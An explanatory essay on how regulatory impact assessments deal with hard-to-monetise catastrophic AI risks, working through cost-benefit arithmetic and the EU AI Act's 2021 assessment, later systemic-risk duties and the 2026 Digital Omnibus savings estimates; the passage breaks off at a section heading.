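# How impact assessments handle catastrophic AI risks that are hard to value in money

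## What an impact assessment is and why catastrophic AI risk is hard to put in one

An impact assessment is a document in which a government compares the expected effects of a proposed rule with those of its alternatives. In the United States it is called a regulatory impact analysis. It usually centres on a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the rule's total costs with its total benefits, in money as far as possible. Officials have long used this method for matters such as car safety and air quality, where they can track the number of crashes and illnesses.

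Rules for the most capable AI systems fit the impact assessment method badly because the rules' main benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that has never happened and has no agreed monetary value. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, call such proposals "not easily susceptible to standard cost benefit analysis approaches". The reasons are easier to see after looking at how officials apply the method to an ordinary rule.

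### The steps of an assessment

Governments carry out impact assessments in much the same order, though the details differ. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists the steps as questions in its *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021). Officials first ask what is going wrong, for whom, on what scale, and whether it is likely to persist if nobody steps in.

Next they describe the baseline, which is what they expect to happen without the rule. They measure every cost and benefit against that baseline, so a mistake in it affects every estimate. Baselines also change over time. A rule that makes AI developers test their models achieves little, and costs little, if most developers were about to start testing anyway.

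The assessment then sets out the alternatives, which might be a stricter rule, a lighter one, a voluntary code or a public information campaign. The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews impact assessments, wants departments to link each alternative to the problem and to consider some that involve no regulation.

For each alternative, officials estimate costs and benefits. Costs include staff time, equipment, paperwork and products that never reach the market. Benefits are mostly harms avoided, which officials try to monetise, or express in money, so that they can compare them with the costs. For deaths they use the value of a statistical life, which is the monetary value of preventing one expected death. It is based on what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 for a safety feature that lowers their own chance of dying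 by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10m, and on average the feature would save one of them. The value of a statistical life in this group is then $10m, roughly the figure US agencies use. Because it is based on small reductions in risk, it does not show how much money anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

Officials assess uncertain harms by their expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A flood that would cost $1bn and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in any year has an expected cost of $10m a year, so a dam that halves the chance has an expected benefit of $5m a year. The actual loss in any year is either nothing or $1bn, but over many rivers and many years the average is a sensible guide.

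Costs often arrive early and benefits late, so officials also discount future sums, scaling them down to make them comparable with present ones. At a discount rate *r*, a sum due in *t* years is divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*. A loss of $1 trillion fifty years from now counts as about $228bn at a rate of 3%, and about $34bn at 7%. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, warns that steps to prevent even extreme harms can look nearly worthless if the harm is far enough away. How much this matters for AI depends on when the harm would occur. A trillion-dollar loss ten years away still counts as about $744bn at 3%.

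Once they have the figures, officials compare the alternatives and usually recommend one. The recommendation is not binding. The European Commission calls an assessment "only an aid" to decisions, and the commissioners may choose differently if they explain why. Before the decision, an office called a scrutiny body checks the quality of the assessment. In the EU this is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, and in the US it is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House.

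Livermore thinks the largest defect in how impact assessments handle catastrophic risk is in this last step, not the arithmetic. The American office reviews only rules that agencies propose, so when an agency proposes nothing, there is no analysis to review. For most catastrophic risks, a government is more likely to do damage by failing to act than by acting rashly, so the most consequential choice usually goes unanalyzed.

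### The dangers that frontier AI rules address

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments that regulate these models worry that one might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyber attack on power grids or hospitals, or that people might lose control of a system that acts on its own. These risks are called catastrophic because they carry a small or unknown chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or damage in the billions of dollars or more. It is also hard to decide which models count as frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for regulating them, defines them partly by their dangerous capabilities, and acknowledges that officials would then have to judge how likely a model is to have such capabilities before they knew whether the rules applied to it.

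### An invented rule

Take a safety rule for AI developers that costs $200m a year. It brings $50m a year of ordinary benefits, say less fraud and fewer data breaches. It also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, by a tenth of whatever that chance is in the baseline. If *p* is the baseline probability of the catastrophe in any one year, the yearly benefit is:

$50m + (0.1 × *p* × $1 trillion)

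If *p* is 0.1%, the expected loss without the rule is $1bn a year. The rule removes a tenth of that, or $100m, which brings its total benefits to $150m against costs of $200m, so it fails. If *p* is 0.3%, the expected loss is $3bn a year, the rule removes $300m of it, and the total benefits rise to $350m, so the rule passes.

In conversation, one expert who put the chance at one in a thousand and another who put it at three in a thousand would hardly notice that they disagreed. Both think a catastrophe very unlikely in any given year. The verdict on the rule nevertheless depends on which of them is right, with the crossing point at 0.15%. (Finding that point is the business of break-even analysis, which has a section of its own.)

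Waiting for evidence does not help much either. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the probability of getting through ten years without one is about 99%. If the yearly chance is 0.3%, the probability is about 97%. Both experts would therefore expect a decade without a catastrophe, so observing one would do little to show whose estimate is better. Even a century without a catastrophe, which has a probability of about 90% on the lower estimate and 74% on the higher one, would not settle the question, and the technology would almost certainly change in that time.

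### Where the numbers give way

The probability is the most obvious weak point, because there is no record of past frequency to estimate it from. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how governments might license frontier AI, notes that drug regulators can draw on more than a century of practice and many recorded harms and near-harms, while AI regulators have no such large samples. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many of the harms frontier AI might cause have neither occurred nor been "meaningfully imagined". An insurer who lacks data on fires at least knows what a fire is, but an assessor of frontier AI cannot assign probabilities across the possible outcomes when most of them have not been identified.

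*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reviews the long-running debate over whether such a number is worth writing down. John Maynard Keynes held that for some questions, such as the prospect of a European war, there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability. Milton Friedman replied that we may treat people as if they assigned probabilities to everything, since they have to act in any case. Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman, arguing that officials can't opt out of having a policy the way they can decline a bet, because doing nothing is also a policy. An official who rejects the invented rule on cost-benefit grounds is therefore betting, at least implicitly, that *p* is below 0.15%.

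The argument is good, but it shows only that a decision implies a number (or at least a range), not that the number is informative. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Phillips-Robins also quotes, made the point that a political scientist could no doubt be persuaded to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asked whether anyone would act on that estimate. Phillips-Robins answers that officials should work to improve their estimates, since rules of thumb suffer from the same biases as numerical guesses. That seems right, but an official would still not know this year whether to write 0.1% or 0.3%.

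The $1 trillion loss figure is just as uncertain. The value of a statistical life comes from small, everyday risks, and applying it to millions of deaths at once is a big stretch. Livermore points out that if everyone died, adding up the value of every living person's life would still leave out all the future lives lost. A later section covers the objections to pricing mass death, but there is also a statistical problem. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes have what statisticians call a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The few worst pandemics account for most pandemic deaths. If AI catastrophes follow that pattern, the expected loss depends mainly on events larger than any people have seen, and a small change in the assumed tail can change it greatly. In the invented example, raising the loss from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would lift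 the benefits to $1.05bn a year at the lower probability, and the rule that had failed would pass, with benefits about five times its costs.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, with a fat enough tail and standard assumptions about how people value income and dislike risk, the expected loss becomes infinite and society ought to spend nearly everything it has on prevention. Phillips-Robins does not accept the infinite result, since human extinction limits how bad things can be. But someone still has to decide where to set that limit, and the answer depends heavily on the decision. If extinction is counted as a large enough loss, the mere suggestion that an activity might cause it can also outweigh any ordinary benefit. For example, some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth, and on a strict reading of expected value that might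 have been enough to ban them. Phillips-Robins proposes calculating the expected value first, then requiring a plausible case in words for any policy that rests on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

Even if everyone agreed on the probability and the loss, they would still need to know how the rule changes the risk. The one-tenth reduction in the invented example is as much a guess as the other figures. If the reduction were a twentieth, the benefits at the higher probability of 0.3% would fall from $350m to $200m, which is what the rule costs. A drug regulator can look at a trial, but the effect of an AI safety rule depends on whether the required tests find the dangerous capability, whether the developer's fix holds up, and whether somebody outside the rule's reach builds the same thing. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which favours such rules, lists how well anyone can anticipate and mitigate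 the risks as an open question. It also warns that companies might move to countries with lighter rules, and that the approach might need to change if millions of actors could afford to build such models instead of a handful. In the worst case, a rule could raise the risk it was meant to lower. Officials will not learn much from experience after adoption either, because a year without a catastrophe is likely if the rule works and almost as likely if it does not.

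The $200m is easier to estimate, because companies know roughly what auditors and compliance staff cost and have every reason to tell the government. There are no comparable bills for a catastrophe that did not happen. This imbalance is common in ordinary regulation. According to the OECD's *Putting people at the core of regulatory design* (2025), more than three-quarters of EU member states systematically quantify the costs of proposed rules, but just over half do not systematically quantify the benefits, and this has changed little since 2017. The gap can be wider in AI policy. *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance*, a report by the consultancy Frontier Economics that the UK government published, estimated how different kinds of rule would affect the value of the AI market and found that prohibitions would reduce it most. But Frontier Economics wrote that it was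 "not possible, at the moment, to quantify" the benefits of preventing harm.

Both the costs and the benefits of regulating AI can be hard to count. The essay *Could regulatory cost-benefit analysis stop frontier AI* points out that the benefits of AI that a rule delays count as costs of the rule, and the risks of AI that it removes count as benefits. These delayed benefits are very hard to estimate. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), argues that regulation "will get in the way of continued progress in AI that delivers extraordinary benefits", but those benefits are about as speculative as the catastrophe. Only the compliance costs can be estimated reliably, and they may be the smallest item in the assessment.

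So the method does not always work against regulation. The essay on frontier AI opens with the worry that it might, but ends with doubt that the method is skewed. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. An official who estimates the probability of a catastrophe may get a very strong case for a rule, whereas omitting the estimate leaves only a list of costs.

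### Leaving a benefit without a price

Officials who cannot defend a number often leave the benefit unmonetised, which is different from counting it as zero. In the invented example, entering zero for the catastrophe gives the rule benefits of $50m and costs of $200m, a net loss of $150m a year whatever the facts about AI. If officials leave the benefit unmonetised, the assessment reports that loss together with a lower chance of catastrophe. Somebody then has to decide whether the lower chance is worth $150m a year, which is hard, but a minister can at least argue about it. A summary table that shows only the minus $150m hides the difference between the two approaches.

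Agencies do sometimes enter a true zero. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has allowed them in some circumstances to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. More often, agencies switch between the two treatments in a way that invites dispute, as happened recently in the US in a field with far better data than AI. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The change came in a rule that weakened pollution limits for power plant turbines, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision".

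An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetising an effect "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" it, and the agency said it would keep counting emissions. The spokesperson was right as a matter of logic. But *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, objects that in practice the analysis looks only at the costs to the regulated industry, after decades in which the agency used peer-reviewed methods to put a monetary value on the benefits. The EPA could still publish tonnes of pollution. An official who doesn't put a monetary value on the risk of an AI catastrophe usually has no physical quantity to report instead, only a description in words.

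## The EU AI Act's 2021 impact assessment

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, together with a staff document titled *Impact Assessment* (SWD(2021) 84). *Impact Assessment* estimates what the rules would cost but puts no figure on the harms they were meant to prevent. It also describes no catastrophic risks from AI. It is therefore mostly useful as an example of how officials choose between alternatives when they can put a monetary value on the costs but not the benefits.

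### What EU guidance asks for

When officials can't monetise an effect, the Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines tell them to quantify it in another way if they can, or else to describe it in words and explain why they give no figure. Officials can still compare policy options, for instance by finding the cheapest that meets a fixed objective or by scoring each against several criteria.

The guidelines also list the grounds on which the EU can act. The European Commission relied on two of them for the AI Act. One is that existing rules have failed, for example because circumstances have changed. The other is the protection of fundamental rights, since even an efficient economy can produce results that are "unacceptable in terms of equity". Officials who rely on the second ground don't have to show that protecting a right is worth more than it costs.

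The AI Act's impact assessment compared the policy options on how well each would achieve four objectives, and then on efficiency, coherence with other EU law, and proportionality. The objectives were safe AI systems that respect existing law on fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement, and a single market without conflicting national rules.

The market objectives are prominent partly for legal reasons. The Commission based most of the proposal on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely. The overall aim was therefore to make the single market function properly, and officials had to present preventing harm as part of that aim.

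### The problem and the baseline

The Commission named six problems. AI could endanger people's safety and violate their rights, and authorities lacked the powers and skills to check whether it did. Companies were unsure how existing law applied to them, public mistrust could slow the use of AI, and member states might each write their own rules.

The evidence on rights came mostly from individual cases. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal stopped a credit company from using certain statistical methods to score applicants. A Dutch court ruled against a government system for detecting welfare fraud. In the UK, a speech recognition system meant to catch cheating in English exams reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. These cases show that the harm occurs but not how often, and the Commission acknowledged that the size of the risk to rights "remains difficult to quantify".

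Officials also drew on a public consultation, in which 83% of respondents called the danger to safety an important or very important concern. The figure measures worry among people who chose to respond.

The baseline was a future with no specific EU law on AI. Under it, reviews of the rules on machinery and consumer products would go ahead, new rules for online platforms would cover some uses of AI, and companies would keep writing voluntary ethics codes. The Commission cited forecasts that the EU's AI market would be worth between €32bn and €66bn in 2025, but it could say only that violations of rights and exposure to safety risks might grow as AI developed.

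The Commission thought the market forecasts may have been too high because they left out the possibility of a public backlash. In March 2020 one forecaster expected the facial recognition market to grow by 14.5% a year until 2027. Three months later, after claims that the technology was discriminatory, IBM stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. If regulation prevents such a backlash, it could enlarge the AI market rather than shrink it. The argument is plausible, but the decisions of a few companies about one controversial product are weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry.

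### From a voluntary label to rules for all AI

The Commission compared five alternatives, which it numbered 1, 2, 3, 3+ and 4.

| Alternative | Systems covered | What it would require | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Any system whose provider joins | Standards for data, records, transparency, human oversight and accuracy | The provider, then a national authority |
| 2. Separate laws for each sector | Risky uses named in each law | Different duties in each sector, and bans on some practices | The authorities for each sector |
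| 3. One law for high-risk AI | Systems on a high-risk list | The standards in 1, made binding, with the bans in 2 | The provider or an outside body before sale, then market authorities |
| 3+. The same law with codes of conduct | As in 3, and other systems by choice | As in 3, with voluntary codes for the rest | As in 3, with self-assessment under the codes |
| 4. One law for all AI | Every AI system | As in 3 | As in 3 |

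The Commission chose option 3+. It thought a voluntary label might build some trust but would do little for legal certainty or a single market. Separate laws could fit each use more closely, but might define AI in conflicting ways and take a long time to pass.

Option 3+ made a small change to option 3. Industry bodies would write codes of conduct for lower-risk AI, and a company that falsely claimed to follow one would be committing an unfair commercial practice. Officials also considered a formal label for these systems but dropped it because small companies might find it costly and buyers might confuse it with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry.

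Alternatives 3+ and 4 impose the same duties, but 4 extends them from high-risk systems to all AI systems. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk, so alternative 4 would cover roughly seven to twenty times as many. The summary says 3+ is preferred because it offers "proportionate safeguards against the risks posed by AI" while keeping costs to a minimum.

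Whether the wider coverage would be worth the money depends on how much harm the other 85% to 95% of systems do. The Commission had no figure for that harm, and it treated every use outside its high-risk list as low-risk. Given that list, option 3+ is the obvious choice, so the decision depended mostly on how officials drew up the list.

### How officials decided what was high-risk

An AI system would automatically count as high-risk if it controls a safety function in a product that already needs testing by an outside body, as many medical devices do.

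For other systems, officials used ten criteria. These included how widely people used the system, whether it had already caused harm or "significant concerns", how severe the harm could be, and how many people it could affect. Officials also considered whether those people could opt out, whether they were vulnerable, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, and whether existing law dealt with the problem. They started from 132 uses of AI in a draft international standards document and added others from the consultation and the European Parliament.

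This is a reasonable way to rank uses when nobody has good data, and the Commission acknowledged that "robust and representative evidence for harms inflicted by the use of AI is scarce". But the account of the method doesn't include weights for the criteria, so two careful officials could rank the same system differently.

The Commission also considered letting developers judge their own systems against general criteria. It accepted that this might catch dangerous uses missing from its own list, but rejected the idea because companies would not know in advance whether the law applied to them and would have to spend money finding out. Instead, the Commission would be able to add uses to the list later, after a new impact assessment and a consultation.

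### What the rules would cost

The cost estimates started with a study the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021) based its estimates on the time staff would spend on each new task. It costed five requirements separately: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. It then added the cost of conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules.

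The Commission's draft assessment gave these costs for the preferred alternative:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, one-off | €6,000–7,000 per application |
| Meeting the requirements, recurring | €5,000–8,000 per application |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 per application |
| Auditing the company's quality management system | €1,000–2,000 a day |
| Renewing that audit | €300 an hour |
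| National authorities | 1–25 full-time staff per member state |
| EU-level staff | 5 full-time staff |

For the whole EU, the European Commission estimated compliance costs of €100m to €500m by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. The upper figure is easy to reproduce. If *M* is the size of the AI market, *h* the share of it that is high-risk, and *k* the cost of compliance as a share of spending on those systems, then:

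total cost = *M* × *h* × *k*

The highest market forecast (€66bn), with the highest share of high-risk systems (15%) and a compliance cost of 5%, gives a total of €495m. The lowest forecast (€32bn), with a share of 5% and a cost of 4%, gives €64m, somewhat below the published minimum.

The €500m excludes verification, which the Commission estimated would cost another 2–5% of investment in high-risk AI. On the same assumptions, verification could add as much as €495m, so €500m may be only about half of the law's maximum cost.

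The executive summary also states that companies whose AI is not high-risk "would not have to incur any costs". This is a slight exaggeration, because the preferred option places some inexpensive duties on systems outside the high-risk list. A company with a chatbot would have to tell people they were talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and anyone publishing a deepfake would usually have to label it.

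### What happened to the benefits

The draft assessment also had a table of benefits, but it gave no figures for them. It listed fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, and a larger number of beneficial applications of AI, as "not quantifiable". Greater trust, legal certainty and wider use of AI were listed as "not directly quantifiable".

In a note under the table, the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) defines "not quantifiable" as impossible to calculate, and gives the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights as an example. It uses "not directly quantifiable" for figures that could in theory be calculated with much more data or many assumptions.

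The distinction is useful, but the Commission applied it oddly. It put safety and fundamental rights on the same line and called both impossible to calculate, although its example covers only rights. Refusing to price a right is defensible, because courts don't judge discrimination by whether its benefits exceeded its costs. But officials routinely price deaths and injuries. If an AI system misdiagnoses patients or a robot injures workers, the obstacle is a lack of data on how often it happens. By the Commission's own definitions, the benefit of preventing these harms belongs in the second category.

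A catastrophe would also belong there, at least in part. Describing such a benefit as calculable with heroic assumptions lets readers list the assumptions and see which ones matter, rather than ending the discussion by calling it impossible to calculate.

Elsewhere in the document, the Commission cited an estimate by the European Parliament's researchers that a common EU framework on the ethics of AI could add €294.9bn to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. Just 1% of that GDP gain would be about six times the highest estimate of compliance costs. The officials were sensible to leave the figure out of their table of benefits, because it depends on a long chain of guesses about trust and investment and would have made almost any version of the law look worthwhile.

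In the assessment, the Commission quantified only costs. It avoided counting the benefits as zero by treating the protection of safety and rights as an objective to meet at a reasonable cost. This method works well enough for choosing between a label and a binding law, but it is much less useful for deciding how strict the law should be, because each extra safeguard has a cost and no measured benefit.

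### The scrutiny body's two opinions

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board received the draft in November 2020, met in December and gave a negative opinion. The department in charge had to revise and resubmit the draft.

The Board had three main objections. The draft did not explain how the law would fit with other plans, especially new rules on who pays when AI causes damage. It described the legal form of each alternative but gave little detail about its content. It also omitted some alternatives and did not explain why it had discarded others. Finally, it did not show how large the costs would be for the systems the law covered, or whether those costs might keep small companies out of the market.

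The Board's more detailed comments were more critical. It wanted a firm justification for the four practices the Commission planned to ban and for the list of high-risk systems. It asked how officials could reliably identify high risks when they had themselves described AI as complex, changeable and unpredictable, and how companies could have legal certainty if the list kept changing. It also asked whether developers would move high-risk work outside Europe, and what success would look like.

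The Commission resubmitted the assessment in February 2021, and the Board gave a positive second opinion. It noted "substantial changes and significant improvements", particularly in the content of the alternatives and the links with other laws. The revised, published version describes each alternative in detail, sets out the ten criteria for high-risk systems, and has a table of the choices that officials considered and dropped. To preserve legal certainty as the list of high-risk systems changes, it provides for limits on what the Commission can add and time for companies to adapt.

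The Board still found that the revised draft did not clearly justify its cost figures or give their sources. It asked for an explanation of the method and a detailed discussion of "where and why the presented costs deviate from the supporting study". Without these, it could not easily judge whether fixed costs would shut out small companies and new entrants. Even so, it allowed the proposal to go ahead. The supporting study is dated April 2021, the same month as the proposal, so the Board was presumably comparing the draft with an earlier version of the study.

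The Board did not ask in either opinion for an estimate of the harm that the law would prevent. It questioned the costs closely both times, but attached the table of "not quantifiable" benefits to its positive opinion without criticism. This may have been realistic, since the data did not exist, but the European Commission's own reviewers still tested the costs much more severely than the benefits. Reviewers who work this way will tend to catch rules that cost too much, but may miss rules that prevent too little harm.

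The timing also limited what the review could change. In February 2020, nine months before the Board saw the draft, the Commission published a white paper that proposed requirements for high-risk applications, and then consulted the public on them. The assessment's preferred option follows the same approach. The Board improved the explanation, and perhaps the details, but the broad choice was already public.

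### The argument over 17%

The gap between the cost estimates in the assessment and the supporting study soon led to a public dispute. The study assumed that a typical AI system was worth €170,000 and estimated that meeting all five requirements would cost about €29,000, or 17% of that value. The Commission's one-off figure of €6,000–7,000 is about 4%.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the 17% figure to estimate that the law would cost the European economy €31bn over five years. Three of the study's authors replied that this misread the figure, which applied only to high-risk systems and assumed a company that started with none of the required measures. Most AI would face no such cost, and many companies already tested their systems and kept records.

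With a market of €66bn, the formula above gives €11.2bn if the 17% applies to every AI system, and about €1.7bn if it applies only to the 15% that are high-risk. Also replacing 17% with 5% brings the total down to the Commission's €495m. It is right to count only high-risk systems when estimating the cost of a law for high-risk AI, and that correction accounts for most of the difference between €11.2bn and €495m.

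The remaining gap, between €1.7bn and €495m, depends on how many of the required precautions companies would take without the Act. The European Commission described its requirements as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent business operators". If so, those precautions belong in the baseline, and an assessor has to deduct them from the benefits as well as the costs. The Commission did not quantify the benefits, so nobody could check whether it had done this.

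The share of systems that are high-risk matters just as much, since doubling it doubles the total cost. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, classified 106 business uses of AI under the proposed law. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and could not classify the other 40%. The sample was not representative, so the 18% does not refute the Commission's range of 5–15%. The unclassified 40% is more worrying, because if specialists could not tell whether so many uses were high-risk, any estimate of the share was unreliable, and so was the claim that a fixed list would give companies legal certainty.

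### Where frontier AI would have fitted

The assessment mostly covers harms to one person or one group at a time. Officials described safety risks such as a medical system that misdiagnoses patients who were missing from its training data, a factory robot that hurts a worker, and stickers on a stop sign that make a driverless car read it as a speed sign. They also described risks to rights from surveillance, manipulation and unfair decisions on jobs, credit and welfare. They discussed cyber attacks on AI systems at some length, but not attacks that people might carry out with the help of AI. The six problems, the baseline and the descriptions of the alternatives do not mention biological weapons or the loss of human control over a powerful system.

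The impact assessment uses words that later became important, but with other meanings. The Commission called AI a "general-purpose technology", as an economist might describe electricity, and wrote of "general purpose social scoring" by governments. It noted that advanced models "work with billions of parameters" to argue that European companies needed a large single market to build models on that scale. Renda and colleagues came a little closer to discussing long-term danger. Their list of interests that AI could affect included lasting damage to the living standards of future generations.

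The ten criteria could have handled a catastrophic risk fairly well. They cover severity, the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible, and they count "significant concerns" as well as past harm. But officials applied them to uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. A model that can write an essay, debug software and answer questions about viruses has no single intended use to assess. Under the preferred alternative, such a model would have faced the strict rules only if someone built it into a system on the list. Lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models, but the 2021 assessment had not compared alternatives for regulating them.

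## How the EU AI Act was later changed without a full impact assessment

The 2021 assessment covered the Commission's original proposal, which the EU has since changed in two important ways. During the negotiations of 2022 and 2023, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added duties for the most capable AI models, extending the Act to catastrophic risk. In 2026 they passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems and so delayed protections that the Commission had argued for in the 2021 assessment. The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment for either change.

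### Duties on the most capable models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The final Act requires suppliers of these models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data.

Suppliers have further duties if a model carries "systemic risk", which the Act defines as large-scale dangers to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that come with the most advanced capabilities. Its preamble lists examples such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and models that humans fail to control.

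A company with such a model must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyber attacks and theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, a body inside the Commission, supervises compliance.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that threshold. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the group or change the threshold as technology changes.

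Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer can predict it before training starts. A threshold based on it therefore avoids some of the difficulty of defining frontier AI by untested capabilities. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computation. A threshold ten times lower would cover more companies, including smaller ones, and one ten times higher might have covered almost nobody when the Act passed. An impact assessment would normally compare choices like these.

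### What the 2016 agreement requires

In a 2016 agreement with Parliament and the Council on better law-making, the Commission promised to assess its own proposals if it expected them to have significant economic, environmental or social effects.

The agreement requires much less of Parliament and the Council. They assess their own "substantial" amendments when they consider it "appropriate and necessary", and each institution decides what counts as substantial. They generally start from the Commission's assessment, which for the AI Act contained nothing on general-purpose models. The Commission may also add to its assessment during the negotiations, whether or not the other two ask it to.

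Neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have published an impact assessment of the systemic-risk duties, although one may exist. Under the Council's negotiating position of December 2022, the Commission would have decided later how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The final Act instead set out separate duties for general-purpose AI models in its own text.

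In the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission acknowledged that duties added in the negotiations brought extra costs that the 2021 assessment had not covered. It gave the example of a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. The systemic-risk duties were also added in the negotiations and brought costs that the assessment had not covered, but the Commission gave no figure for those costs.

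Officials could have assessed the changes in 2023 without putting a monetary value on catastrophe. They could have counted the models above each possible threshold, estimated the staff time needed for testing, and asked how many developers already did such testing. They could also have compared binding duties with the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy favoured in November 2023. The Commission had used much the same method in 2021. Such an assessment would have shown what each alternative cost and whom it covered, though not how far the duties would reduce the risk.

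The negotiators had a fair excuse for not doing a full assessment. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year and a half after the Commission's proposal, and a proper assessment could have delayed the whole Act for months while the technology kept changing. The excuse is weaker for the period after the political agreement of December 2023, because the duties did not apply for another 20 months. That was enough time to publish an assessment and adjust the threshold if necessary.

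### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI neither suspended nor deferred the duties for AI models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. It mainly affected the high-risk rules from the Commission's original proposal.

Most of those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. Companies expected to rely on harmonised standards, detailed technical specifications that help them show they comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the standards, and many member states were late to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.

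On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of standards or other guidance, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. It also proposed to end companies' duties to ensure AI literacy among their staff and to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the final version has fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. This delays the rules by 16 months for the first group and 12 months for the second.

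The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains why the Commission skipped an impact assessment. The Commission called the amendments "technical in nature" and said that there were no alternatives it could meaningfully compare. It instead published the staff working document, which explains each change, summarizes consultations, and estimates savings.

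### The savings the Commission counted

The European Commission estimated that the changes would save €297.2m to €433.2m a year:

| Change | Estimated saving a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| End the AI literacy duty on companies | €222.75m | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
| Delay the high-risk rules | €68m–204m | Compliance costs 34% more without standards |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7m | Authorities need 62 fewer staff overall |
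| Simplify documents for companies just above the small-business limit | €2.5m | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
| End registration of exempt systems | €148,500 | 1,485 companies save €100 each |

The European Commission publicized a much larger saving of up to €5bn by 2029 in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), but that figure covers a wider package of digital measures, most of which have nothing to do with the AI Act.

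The literacy duty accounts for between half and three-quarters of the total, and the estimate for it is weak. The Commission multiplied the number of companies with ten or more employees that use AI by €1,000. It described the average as "up to" €1,000, which makes that figure a maximum, but used it for both the low and high ends of the total. The Commission also wrote that the duty had failed to achieve its objective, but its evidence was about companies' spending and their uncertainty about the rules, and did not show whether staff had learned anything.

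Officials based the estimate for the delay on the compliance and verification costs in the 2021 assessment, which the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had said were not clearly justified. They took those costs to be €200m to €600m a year and asked companies how much more they would pay without standards. Of the respondents, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and 40% could not give a figure.

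The average of 34% is easy to reproduce, but only by counting an increase of zero for every company that gave no figure:

(0.20 × 80%) + (0.133 × 65%) + (0.267 × 35%) + (0.40 × 0%) = 34%

Leaving those companies out would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113m and €340m, so the Commission probably understated its own case on this point. But the survey had only 44 responses, and the exact percentages imply that either 15 or 30 companies answered this question. They had all signed a voluntary pledge to follow parts of the Act early, so they were hardly typical.

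The Commission also listed the saving from the delay as recurring every year and included it in the annual total. The saving is temporary, because the delay lasts 12 to 16 months and the extra cost it avoids would last only until standards arrived.

### The protection it did not count

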